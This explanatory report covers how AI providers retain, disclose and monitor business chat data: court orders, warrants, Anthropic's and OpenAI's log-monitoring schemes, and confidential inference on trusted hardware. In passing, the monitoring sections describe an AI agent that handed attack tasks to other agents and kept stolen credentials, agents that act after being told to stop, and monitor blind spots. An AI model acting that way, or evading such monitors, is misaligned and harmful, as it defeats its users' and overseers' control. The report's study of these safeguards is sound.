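OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with European privacy law and was hard to carry out. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection. Dataconomy's *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats* (2025) reports that he stressed OpenAI's own terms, which allow it to keep data to meet legal requirements. The general duty to preserve chats ended on 26 September 2025 under a deal between the parties. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still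 had to keep what it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. In October 2025, OpenAI was holding user data from April to September 2025 in a separate store that only a small legal and security team could access.

Whether OpenAI had to keep chats and whether it had to hand them over were separate disputes. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. It later asked for 20 million, which Wang ordered OpenAI to produce in November 2025, relying in part on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million in a different case. OpenAI asked her to reconsider and then appealed to Stein, who upheld the order on 5 January 2026. In *Heppner*, Rakoff quoted that ruling for the point that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily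 disclosed to a platform that keeps them in the normal course of business.

OpenAI complied, masking personal details in the chats and limiting what the newspaper's side could copy. Masking would do little for a company, because removing an engineer's name from a pump-timing routine still leaves the routine exposed. The company would depend on the court's controls over who may see the material, and on the argument that disclosure under a court order is not voluntary. But the sample came from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024, before the preservation order existed, so OpenAI produced chats it had kept without being ordered to.

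A court order therefore overrides a deletion promise. ZDR protects the customer better because a provider cannot produce a prompt it never stored, though a court might still order it to start storing future ones. In 2007 a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a search site for shared files, to start saving visitor records that had until then only passed through its servers' memory. None of the published orders against OpenAI required it to start storing ZDR customers' data.

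ZDR also does not protect copies the customer keeps. The FBI took Heppner's documents from his home and needed nothing from Anthropic. Brackwell's laptops hold unencrypted transcripts of coding sessions, and an opponent in a lawsuit can demand them from Brackwell directly.

### Warrants, secrecy orders and data held abroad

Police and prosecutors can also request chats from the provider. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* report on the growing number of Americans whose chats have become public in court, some after requests from law enforcement. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, US investigators generally need a search warrant to get the content of messages from the company that stores them. Courts have said little about how the act applies to chatbots, though OpenAI's published policy requires a warrant for content.

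A judge can forbid the provider from telling the customer about the demand if notice would endanger someone or seriously harm the investigation. Since 2017, Justice Department policy has generally limited these secrecy orders to a year. The department also advises prosecutors to seek a business's data from the business itself unless that would compromise the case, so Brackwell would normally receive the demand and could contest it. If Brackwell were the suspect, it might learn of the search only after the order expired.

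Under the CLOUD Act, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if it stores the data abroad. Congress passed the act in March 2018, when the Supreme Court was already considering a dispute over Microsoft's 2013 refusal to hand over emails that it kept in Ireland. A provider can ask a judge to cancel a demand that conflicts with foreign law, but the act's own procedure for this covers only countries that have an agreement with the United States, such as the UK and Australia.

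A European company that pays an American provider extra for regional storage is therefore still exposed to an American warrant, and European privacy law may forbid the transfer that the warrant requires. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French approval, though he said it had not happened. The act also covers only data in the provider's "possession, custody, or control", so if a customer keeps the only log on its own servers, investigators have to serve the customer.

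## Misuse monitoring without provider-held logs

If a customer holds the only log of its AI use, the provider cannot search that log for signs of crime. This used to matter less, because a provider could check each request from a zero-data-retention (ZDR) customer while processing it and then discard the text. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that such checks were too weak for its most capable models and required even ZDR customers to accept 30-day data retention to use those models. Many objected. By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had each introduced a system in which automated software monitors a log that the customer controls.

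### Misuse that shows only across many requests

Providers screen requests with classifiers, programs that score text for signs of harm. A classifier that sees one request at a time can catch a plain demand for a weapon design, but it is much worse at catching a harmful project whose parts all look innocent. Suppose a thief steals one of Brackwell's API keys and uses it to plan a break-in at a water company. The thief sends separate requests about a make of pump controller, a network program, and the water company's suppliers. Brackwell's own engineers ask such questions every week, so only the whole series looks suspicious. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, OpenAI gave a similar example, in which requests that each look like ordinary research may together reveal an attempted cyberattack.

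According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work, and espionage or extortion campaigns become visible only when a classifier can compare many requests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organizations that Anthropic documented in September. An AI agent in that operation delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

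Monitoring is also used to detect harm that no person intended. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that continues to act after its user has told it to stop. The action itself may be an ordinary command, so a monitor needs access to the earlier instruction to detect the problem.

According to Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of the company's safety goals, staff sent its leadership an internal report on 29 March about how different retention policies could improve its safeguards. In May the company announced a major project to change retention for certain future models.

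### Anthropic's 30-day rule

The rule took effect on 9 June 2026 and first applied to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Both are Covered Models, which Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines as models that are a substantial step up in capability and create a higher risk if misused. Anthropic has since added versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both.

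Most customers noticed no change, because Anthropic was already keeping their data. Firms with ZDR had to give it up to use the new models, but Anthropic lets them do this for a single workspace, a subdivision of the company's account, and keep ZDR in the others. Brackwell could therefore use Fable in a workspace for published manuals and an older model in a separate workspace for its control software. But the firm probably most wants the stronger model for its control software.

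By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained text. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged it, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days, with its usual exceptions for flagged content and legal duties.

At first, Bedrock customers also had to share their prompts with Anthropic, and they could opt in only through an API because the AWS web console had no setting for it at launch. Three days later, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models, citing a US export control directive. InfoQ (2026) advised teams that had turned on sharing in those three days to restore zero retention, and took Anthropic's signals to mean that retention would become normal for frontier models. The models later returned, and AWS now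 holds the retained data itself.

Companies that build products on Claude had to pass the rule on to their customers. Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, made Fable 5 optional. Harvey's *Extended AI Features* lists the model as having no ZDR and open to human review. A law firm that had promised its clients otherwise would have had to leave it off.

Anthropic heard objections from customers in discussions with more than 100 of them, including every US bank that regulators class as systemically important to the world economy. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, these firms generally accepted the security reasons for keeping data but objected to Anthropic holding it. A bank that lets another company hold its data has to notify its own customers, change contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audit. Many firms must also follow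 rules about who may see particular records, such as privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. They wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own staff, already trained and cleared.

Anthropic's case for the rule depends on evidence it has published only in part. It reports attempted misuse ranging from fraud to destructive autonomous cyberattacks, some of it with credentials stolen from business customers. Anthropic did not say in its announcement how many attacks a 30-day log exposed that a request-by-request check would have missed, so outsiders cannot tell how much security customers gained from having their data retained.

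### Customer-managed keys

Both companies' answers to the objections rely partly on customer-managed keys. The customer creates an encryption key in a key management service, a protected store in its own cloud account, and lets the provider use it in place of the provider's own key.

In the usual design, the main key never leaves that service. The provider encrypts each file with a separate small key, then has the service encrypt the small key with the customer's main key. The provider stores the encrypted file and the encrypted small key together. To read the file again, it must have the service decrypt the small key, which the service won't do if the customer has withdrawn permission.

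Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* describes an option that lets eligible organizations control the key that encrypts data such as their chats, projects and files. The customer can hold the key with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the customer's own audit log records every operation Anthropic performs with it.

Brackwell could use such a key to cut off access to every stored copy at once, including any the provider had forgotten to delete. But while the provider's software has permission to use the key, it can decrypt whatever it needs, and the audit log records only that the software used the key, not what it did with the decrypted text.

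### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that extends its checks on single interactions to related interactions over time. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's rule requiring data logs, since OpenAI believed it could serve its most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data.

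For a zero-data-retention (ZDR) customer, prompts and outputs stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores them on its own machines, encrypted with the customer's keys, which OpenAI's staff do not have. In both versions, automated systems scan the content for patterns such as repeated probing of the safeguards, coordination between accounts, and threats disguised as routine research.

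When the monitor finds something, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to take enforcement action. Its staff do not see the content, even after a flag. The customer can investigate in its own records and may choose to send OpenAI material to appeal a decision or explain legitimate work. The existing exception for suspected child abuse images still applies.

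If a thief were using Brackwell's key, OpenAI might learn that the account had triggered a severe alert in a cyberattack category. Brackwell's security team would then check its own log, see requests that none of its engineers had made, and cancel the key. Nobody at OpenAI would have read the timing routine in the same log.

By November, OpenAI's data guide listed ZDR with Private Safety Processing as an option. Customers must set up the storage themselves and meet further technical requirements. Features that ZDR excludes, such as uploaded files, remain unavailable.

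### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September, together with Fable 5.1. Kovacs (2026) reported the start of its public beta on 24 November in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. The three parts of EFS, all optional, are storage in the customer's own cloud account, customer-managed keys, and fully automated review. A firm should check which parts it has turned on, because if it chose only the keys, its log would presumably still be on Anthropic's machines.

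With all three parts in place, prompts and outputs go to the customer's storage on Amazon's or Google's cloud, encrypted with the customer's key. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. The monitor checks a rolling window of recent traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended, such as one that exploits a software flaw to get into an internal database.

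When the monitor detects a possible threat, it creates a Safety Case, which contains neither prompts nor responses. The customer's security team can collect the case from its storage or through an API, add it to the software the team already uses to track security alerts, and then read the underlying conversations in its own log. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot read those conversations.

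Anthropic runs the monitor for customers on its own platform. On Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs it and the data stays within that company's environment. Support for Microsoft's Foundry service was planned but not yet available when the beta opened.

Under EFS, customers cannot start sessions in Anthropic's service for running agents on its own servers. With Covered Models, a customer-managed key also turns off structured outputs, which force the model's answers into a fixed format. Brackwell would have to rewrite any program that depended on either feature.

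The Stack noted that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, although they now choose where. The CX Today headline *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore overstates the change. By default, Anthropic still retains data from Covered Models for 30 days.

Until EFS is ready for them, eligible customers may use the Fable models with ordinary ZDR for their own internal applications. Anthropic may change or withdraw this temporary arrangement, including in response to misuse. AWS will end it for Bedrock customers on 31 December 2026, after which its 30-day retention will apply to them too. If a customer lets Bedrock process requests in several regions, AWS stores each request in the region where it was processed, so firms with data residency obligations will also need to check which regions they allow before then.

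### Whether Anthropic receives the alert

OpenAI says that it receives a signal, but it is less clear whether Anthropic does. Anthropic's September announcement describes flags that go directly to the customer, without requiring review by Anthropic employees. In the descriptions of the public beta, the customer also receives a Safety Case, and neither description mentions a copy for Anthropic.

Anthropic receives signals from its older classifiers, which check requests one at a time, and keeps their verdicts even under ZDR. Under the temporary arrangement for Fable, its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems continue to apply to all traffic. So Anthropic can learn that a single request from Brackwell looked dangerous and can act on it. It is unclear whether anyone at Anthropic also learns that the new monitor has found a pattern across a month of requests. If the API that delivers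 Safety Cases is Anthropic's own, its systems at least handle every case.

It is also unclear how Anthropic's two-year exception for flagged sessions applies to EFS. Anthropic's data guide, which covers EFS, applies the exception "regardless of arrangement", which seems to conflict with the account of EFS in which Anthropic keeps no copy. The exception may apply only to flags from the real-time classifiers, but a customer for whom two-year retention matters should get Anthropic's answer in writing.

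### When OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention

OpenAI said in August that it had designed Private Safety Processing so it could keep offering zero data retention (ZDR). But in its data guide, it reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers after written notice. There are two substitutes for provider-held logs.

Under *Private Retention with Private Safety Processing*, formerly called Eyes Off, OpenAI keeps customer content in encrypted logs on infrastructure that it manages. Its staff are not allowed to review the content unless the law requires it. For two of its interfaces, OpenAI specifies that it may retain flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. OpenAI's guide lists no conditions under which OpenAI would move a customer to this mode. It also does not specify who holds the encryption keys, and refers customers to an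 appendix of the system's technical white paper for more detail.

Under *Safety Retention*, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible breach of its policies or the customer's agreement, and its staff may read that content. OpenAI may impose this on a customer only where reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Retention of all other content does not change.

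Suppose OpenAI tells Brackwell that it can use a new model only under Private Retention. The firm can accept or keep using older models. If it accepts, OpenAI's staff still cannot browse the pump code, but OpenAI now stores some of it in a log, which an intruder might reach or a court might demand. Brackwell could also lose regional storage. OpenAI lists its European region as open to customers in either of the two modes, while regions such as Japan and the United Kingdom require ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring.

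| Arrangement | Where the log is | Who holds the keys | What the provider learns from an alert | Whose staff may read content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic, or with AWS or Google if they run the service | The provider, or the customer where eligible | Everything in the flagged conversation | The provider's approved reviewers |
| Anthropic's EFS, all parts on | The customer's cloud account | The customer | Unclear for the new monitor; verdicts from real-time classifiers | The customer's |
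| OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Infrastructure the customer controls | The customer | Category and severity | The customer's |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | With OpenAI | Not specified in the data guide | Not specified in the data guide | The customer's; OpenAI's only if the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | With OpenAI, for flagged content | Not specified in the data guide | Everything in the flagged content | OpenAI's reviewers |

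### The monitor still reads the text

A monitor cannot judge encrypted text, so the customer's key has to unlock the log for it. The monitoring software belongs to the AI provider or the cloud company, and the customer has to trust that it sends out only the alert. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* names Munish Kumar Sharma, the head of information security at Wells Fargo, among the customers who praised the design. Sharma said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Wells Fargo helped shape EFS, so his praise is good evidence that it meets a large bank's requirements and weaker evidence that the monitor does only what Anthropic describes.

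The provider's machines already process every prompt to answer it, so the monitor adds little exposure at that moment. Without stored logs, there is no month of conversations for an intruder to steal or an employee to open. For most firms that is an improvement, because logs last far longer than a prompt in memory.

Trusted execution environments, which isolate a program from the operator of the machine, could let a customer verify the monitor as well. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team working on privacy-preserving infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk for the computing association USENIX, that such tools can support strong safeguards without routine human access and give stronger guarantees than policy alone. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including where to draw the boundaries of trust and how to handle appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are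 difficult because a provider has to revise its monitor as attackers change their methods, and a customer's check of one version does not cover the next.

There is little outside assessment of either system. The Next Web noted in August that the technical details of OpenAI's system were not public. OpenAI now refers customers to its own white paper, and Anthropic has written its own on the threats to the data it retains and the controls that protect it.

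*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* suggests that anyone who sends private data to an AI service should know where the service stores it, how long it keeps it and what it does with it. The new systems handle storage location well. Anthropic's September announcement mentions a rolling retention window without giving its length. The 30-day rule for the same models is a reasonable guide. CX Today adds that buyers should ask whether "zero retention" extends to metadata, usage records and the safety signals themselves. OpenAI learns something about Brackwell even from a safety signal that contains only a category and severity alongside the firm's name.

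### Costs and false alarms

Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but customers who choose their own storage pay their cloud company to store, write, read and transfer the data. These costs are probably small. If 100 engineers at Brackwell each made 500 agent requests a day, with 400 kilobytes of text per request, they would produce 20 gigabytes a day, or 600 gigabytes over 30 days. At typical list prices of about 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing that would cost around $14 a month. If the monitor read the entire 30-day log every day and Brackwell paid 9 cents for each gigabyte that left its cloud account, the bill would be about $1,600 a month.

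Staff time is likely to cost more. If those engineers ran 50,000 sessions a month and the monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand, Brackwell's security team would have 50 false alarms to investigate. At an hour each, that is more than a week of one person's work every month. Neither company's announcement gives a false-alarm rate. A large bank already has a department for this, but a pump manufacturer may not, and it would be taking over work that the provider's reviewers do under the 30-day rule. Anthropic replies that many of its customers asked for this job because they wanted their own people to do the reviewing.

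A false alarm does more damage when the provider acts on it. Brackwell's engineers might spend a week testing their own controllers for security flaws, and this work would look much like preparation for an attack. OpenAI would see a severe alert in a cyberattack category and could restrict the account without any of its staff knowing what the engineers had been doing. To explain, Brackwell might have to send OpenAI the transcripts it had set up its own storage to protect.

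OpenAI responds that sharing is voluntary and that the customer can decide what is relevant. Brackwell could perhaps send a description of the project and a few harmless excerpts, but a reviewer has good reason to doubt excerpts that the accused chose. A law firm in the same position would also risk waiving privilege by handing over its client's documents.

### A customer that reviews itself

EFS sends its findings to the customer, so a customer planning an attack would receive the warnings about its own conduct. The same problem arises on a smaller scale if the culprit is an employee with influence over the security team. Under the 30-day rule, an Anthropic reviewer with no stake in the customer could read the conversations and decide whether they show misuse.

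Anthropic's description of the threat partly answers this. Much of what Anthropic wants to detect is the theft of a legitimate company's credentials or an agent that has gone out of control, and in both cases the customer is a victim with good reason to act. Anthropic also limits EFS to eligible organizations that request access. The partners it names in the design are mostly large, closely regulated firms such as Morgan Stanley, which a criminal group would have trouble impersonating. The answer becomes weaker as EFS spreads to smaller firms that Anthropic knows less well.

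OpenAI's system handles this better, because OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert whether or not the customer acts on it. The company can suspend an account on that basis, but it cannot find out what the account holder was building unless the customer agrees to show it. Anthropic can still use its real-time classifiers and withdraw a customer's access.

Software may eventually also investigate suspected misuse. Anthropic aims to have a system by 1 January 2027 that investigates suspected attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with cyberattacks on some of its products. Such a system could examine a customer's log without an employee reading it. A wrongly suspected customer would then have to clear itself through the software or show its secrets to a person.

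## How trusted execution environments hide data from the provider

An automated monitor keeps people away from a customer's text, but the provider or its cloud company can normally still inspect the memory of the machine running the monitor and the model. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents the machine's operator from doing this. Intel, AMD and Nvidia build TEEs into some of their data-centre chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out machines that use the technology. Confidential inference means running an AI model inside a TEE in a way that customers can check.

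Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three requirements for the hardware in their design paper. It must keep the TEE's memory out of reach of everything else on the machine, even the operating system's kernel, which can ordinarily read any program's memory. It must disable debugging tools that would let someone pause the program and inspect it. It must also be able to produce an attestation, a signed statement of which code is running that someone can check remotely.

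The model still works on plaintext inside the TEE, so the customer's protection depends on which program runs there and what it does with the text.

### A confidential request from start to finish

Suppose Brackwell's coding agent sends the failing pump test to a confidential service. Most of the work happens before any code leaves the laptop.

When the provider's machine starts up, it loads the inference program into the trusted execution environment (TEE). The hardware runs the program through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the program changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different program with the same fingerprint. The hardware also fingerprints the start-up code and the operating system, so that nobody can hide a tampered layer beneath an unmodified program. Together these fingerprints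 are called the measurement.

When Brackwell's software connects, it sends a random number it has never used before. The TEE creates a public key and a matching private key, and keeps the private key in its protected memory. The hardware then puts the measurement, the random number and the public key into one document and signs it with its own key, which the hardware vendor vouches for.

Brackwell's software now has four things to check:

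- The signature must trace back to a hardware maker or cloud company that Brackwell trusts to measure code honestly.
- The random number must be the one it just sent. Otherwise someone could replay an old document from a machine that has since changed.
- Debugging must be off, because an operator can watch a TEE that runs in debug mode.
- The measurement must match the fingerprint of a program that Brackwell has decided to accept, normally one whose code the provider has published.

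The software should send the prompt only if every check passes. Before sending it, the software encrypts it so that only the holder of the TEE's private key can read it. The signed document contains the matching public key, so nobody between the customer and the TEE can substitute their own.

The request then takes the usual route through the provider's network. The gateway, which would normally read the whole request, can read only the routing information because the rest is encrypted. The TEE decrypts the prompt, runs the model, encrypts the answer for Brackwell's software and sends it back by the same route. On the next turn, the agent resends the whole transcript with the same protection. If the provider moves the session to another machine, Brackwell's software has to repeat the checks, because that machine has its own keys and might be running different software.

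Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a version in which the customer's own key service checks the TEE. Brackwell would encrypt the prompt with a key held in that service and set the service to release the key only to a TEE with an approved measurement. This is stricter than the usual use of customer-managed keys because only one particular program can use the key.

### The program behind the fingerprint

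A matching fingerprint proves which program the TEE is running, but not that the program is harmless. Somebody still has to read the source code to check that it doesn't save or forward the prompts.

Developers can publish this code without revealing secrets. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose loader that contains none and treats the weights as data that arrives later, in encrypted form. One loader can serve many models and may not need to change often. The developer and the cloud company could instead share the code only with each other. Both could then check it, but a customer like Brackwell would have to trust what they say about it.

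Reading the source code is not quite enough, because the machine runs a compiled version, and whoever compiled it could have added a way to read the data. The best remedy is a reproducible build, which produces exactly the same file every time, so anyone can compile the source and compare the result with the published program.

The amount of code to read depends on the type of TEE. Some TEEs protect a single program, while others protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured both types in *Confidential LLM Inference* and found the virtual machine considerably easier to work with, but its user has to trust the entire operating system and its services. As a pump manufacturer, Brackwell will not audit an operating system, so in practice it would depend on outside experts to examine the published code and on its own software to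 accept only the version they examined.

Attestation can also protect a customer if a court orders the provider to start saving prompts, as one ordered TorrentSpy to start saving visitor records. The provider would have to alter the program, which would change its fingerprint, and Brackwell's software would stop sending requests until somebody at the firm approved the new version. Routine updates cause the same interruption, but a firm that automatically approves every new fingerprint gets no warning.

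### Two companies to keep out

When a developer runs its service on rented machines, Brackwell may want to keep its code from both the developer and the cloud company.

A TEE keeps the cloud company out almost by definition. The developer is harder to exclude because it usually wrote the program inside. If that program copied every prompt to the developer's log, the attestation would still be valid, since it would correctly identify the program. Brackwell has to trust the developer unless it can read and rebuild the program.

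The customer's protection also depends on where the encryption ends. In one common design, the service provider decrypts each request when it arrives and passes the plaintext to the TEE. This hides the model's weights from the provider, which may be all the developer wanted, but it lets the provider see the customer's data. The provider could still truthfully advertise that it uses trusted execution environments.

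| Arrangement | Can the cloud company read prompts? | Can the model's developer read prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's ordinary service on rented machines | Yes, by inspecting memory | Yes |
| Cloud company's own service, with a TEE that protects only the weights | Yes | Only if the cloud company or the program passes them on |
| Prompt encrypted all the way into a TEE that runs the developer's unpublished program | No | Yes, if the program copies them out |
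| Prompt encrypted all the way into a TEE that runs a published program customers can rebuild | No | No |

The "No" entries assume that the hardware works as its makers intend, and researchers have found cases where it doesn't.

Cloud companies also restrict their own staff in ways that customers cannot check remotely. Amazon designed its Nitro system, the hardware and software under its rented machines, to prevent its operators from accessing those machines, and it guarantees this in its service terms. Such claims are hard for outsiders to verify, though Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a third party reviewed Amazon's. They also point out that a cloud company's administrators can usually still shut down, copy or reconfigure a customer's machines, even if they cannot log in to them.

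### Hiding the weights with the same tools

A developer can use attestation to protect its model, just as a customer uses it to protect a prompt. The developer encrypts the weights, which it can then store almost anywhere, including ordinary cloud storage, and a key service holds the key. When a TEE starts, it sends the key service an attestation document containing a fresh public key. The key service checks that the measurement belongs to a program the developer has approved, encrypts the weights' key with that public key, and sends the encrypted key back. The TEE can decrypt the model only after receiving it. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) also describes keeping a proprietary model locked until the hardware has proved that its secure area is authentic and untampered.

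The developer has to choose where to put the key service, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places.

A cloud company's own key service is the most convenient option, but the cloud company could bypass the service's rules, and an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account could rewrite them. If the developer runs the key service on its own machine, nobody else can edit the rules, but the developer must build a secure service and reach it over an outside network. The third option is to generate the key inside the TEE and never let it leave. The RAND report on protecting weights in effect requires this for models that must withstand theft by states. For such models, the developer might even lock out its own staff by destroying the unencrypted weights after training or by training the model inside a TEE.

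A system can have either protection or both. With both, Brackwell's code and the developer's weights are used together in an environment that neither company can inspect, which solves the two-sided problem, at least in theory. Some developers hope to use the same design to place their models on customers' own premises.

### Bringing the AI chip inside

Frontier models run on accelerators, chips that do many multiplications at once. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common. An accelerator is separate from the main processor, so the prompt and the model's weights must be sent to it. A TEE that covered only the main processor would leave them exposed in transit and on the accelerator.

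The cleaner solution is an accelerator with its own TEE, such as Nvidia's H100. The data reaches the chip encrypted, and the plaintext exists only in the chip's private memory. The chip turns off its debugging and measuring features while it works, encrypts the result before it leaves, and can attest to its state. If only the accelerator holds the decryption key, the main processor forwards data it cannot read and needs no TEE. If the main processor has to handle the plaintext first, it needs a TEE too, the two chips must exchange data through an encrypted channel, and the customer needs evidence about both.

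The other solution is a bridge, for accelerators that have no TEE or whose TEE the operator does not use. The main processor's TEE takes control of the accelerator and treats it as an extension of itself. Hardware rules can let only the TEE reach the accelerator, or the operator can make the whole virtual machine the TEE, with the accelerator attached. The second method is simpler but puts the machine's entire operating system inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bridge does not fully protect the data, because the data crosses from processor to accelerator unencrypted.

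Both descriptions assume a single accelerator, but a frontier model does not fit on one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need 13 chips. Each chip computes part of the answer and sends its intermediate results to the others over direct links. If those links are unencrypted, someone who taps them may be able to reconstruct the prompt from the results, as with an unencrypted prompt cache, without breaking into any TEE.

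The design paper explicitly excludes the links between accelerators from its scope. Nvidia's H100 and H200 can encrypt data passing between the main processor and the GPU, but not data on the direct links between GPUs. The newer B200 encrypts both in hardware. So a customer who wants confidential inference on a frontier model should ask which generation of chips the service uses and how many it combines.

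### Services that customers can use

OpenAI introduced Private Inference at its developer conference on 29 September 2026. It is half of a business package called Private Intelligence; the other half is zero data retention with Private Safety Processing. On 25 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of customers had started testing Private Inference. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the product page listed it as Alpha, an early test stage, with a preview for programs that use the API. OpenAI was adding hardware for a wider release but had given no date. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026) added that OpenAI had not announced a price.

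The model needs plaintext, so Faisal's description of prompts and responses as staying encrypted during processing is true only for someone looking from outside. OpenAI calls the hardware "attested confidential environments" and promises that others can verify their security. The value of that promise to Brackwell depends on what it can compare the attestation with, and neither Faisal nor 凤凰网 mentions published source code. If OpenAI lets outsiders read and rebuild the program, the service will protect customers from OpenAI itself. If customers have to accept a fingerprint of code they cannot read, the service will still protect them from OpenAI's cloud companies, but they will have to trust OpenAI about what it put inside.

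OpenAI clearly intends to extend this protection beyond business accounts. Its job advertisement, *software engineer private computing san francisco*, describes a team that builds TEEs and end-to-end encryption into ChatGPT, the API and future consumer devices, so that data stays private "even from OpenAI". The LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* connects this plan to the *New York Times* lawsuit. A provider that cannot read a conversation cannot hand over a readable copy, and OpenAI promised to develop encryption on the user's own device while it was fighting the order to produce 20 million chats.

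Three companies had already built such systems for consumers. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone. It runs on servers with Apple's own chips and TEE design. The phone sends a request only to servers whose software appears in a public log, and Apple publishes that software so that researchers can inspect it. Meta followed in 2025 with Private Processing, which lets WhatsApp users have an AI model summarize their messages without Meta or WhatsApp reading them. Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run its Gemini models in the cloud for features on its Pixel phones. Google keeps its code closed, which *OpenPcc* argues makes the service hard to verify.

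These systems show that a large company can run confidential inference for a mass market. They are little use to Brackwell because the companies built them for features on phones and in apps, and a firm cannot connect a coding agent to them. Their users still have to trust several other parties, and *private ai clouds are the future of inference* lists hardware makers, outside network operators and abuse-monitoring systems among them.

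It is less clear whether Anthropic and Google give businesses the same protection for their strongest hosted models. Anthropic helped write the design paper, but *OpenPcc* observed in June 2026 that the paper came with no implementation anyone could deploy. Anthropic's later Enterprise Frontier Safeguards protect the log but do not hide a prompt from the machine that answers it. Google's private cloud for phones shows that the company can run at least some Gemini models this way, and its cloud division rents confidential machines on which a business can run a model of its choice. Neither is a confidential version of the ordinary Gemini service for businesses. A firm that needs one can ask its account manager whether it is available and which of the two companies in the table above would be unable to see the firm's data.

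Several small companies already sell confidential inference to anyone, mostly with open-weight models. Phala's *Private Inference* lists its own service beside those of Tinfoil, NEAR AI, Privatemode, Fortanix, Chutes and 0G. The models include several versions of GLM 5.3 and a Qwen model with 27 billion weights. Phala offers a single tool for checking the attestations of all seven, and gives customers a signed receipt as proof of how the service handled a request. A program written for OpenAI's interface needs only a new address to switch.

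The market for confidential AI services is still tiny compared with what coding agents use. On 11 November 2026, Phala counted 648,000 tokens a day of traffic through the broker OpenRouter, excluding Phala's direct customers. A coding agent that resends a 400-kilobyte transcript uses about 100,000 tokens in one request, so the daily total equals six or seven such requests. Customers who reach a confidential service through a broker would ordinarily still reveal their plaintext to the broker.

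Brackwell could use these services today, but only with an open-weight model. In a December 2026 comparison of such models, Sebastian Raschka ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first, though still behind the best closed models. A firm with an easy task and a valuable secret might accept a weaker model.

### What the protection costs in speed

Encryption and isolation slow processing. The usual measure is throughput, the amount of text a machine processes per second, and published losses range from almost none to more than half.

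Chrapek and colleagues ran Meta's Llama 2 models on Intel processors and Nvidia H100 GPUs, with and without trusted execution environments. On the H100, the protection reduced throughput by 4 to 8 percent, and the loss shrank as they processed more requests together and used longer prompts. Researchers employed by a vendor measured a loss of 1 to 3 percent on the newer B200 when they configured it well, and 30 to 40 percent with stock software. A third group measured a loss of 35 to 63 percent on the H200.

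| Hardware | Set-up | Performance lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Intel processor | TEE around a single program | 4.8–6.2% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| One Intel processor | TEE around a virtual machine | 5.5–10.7% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Two linked Intel processors | TEE around a virtual machine | 12.1–23.8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Nvidia H100 | The GPU's own TEE | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
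| Nvidia B200 | Well configured | 1–3% | A vendor's researchers |
| Nvidia B200 | Stock software | 30–40% | The same researchers |
| Nvidia H200 | Confidential mode | 35–63% | A third group |

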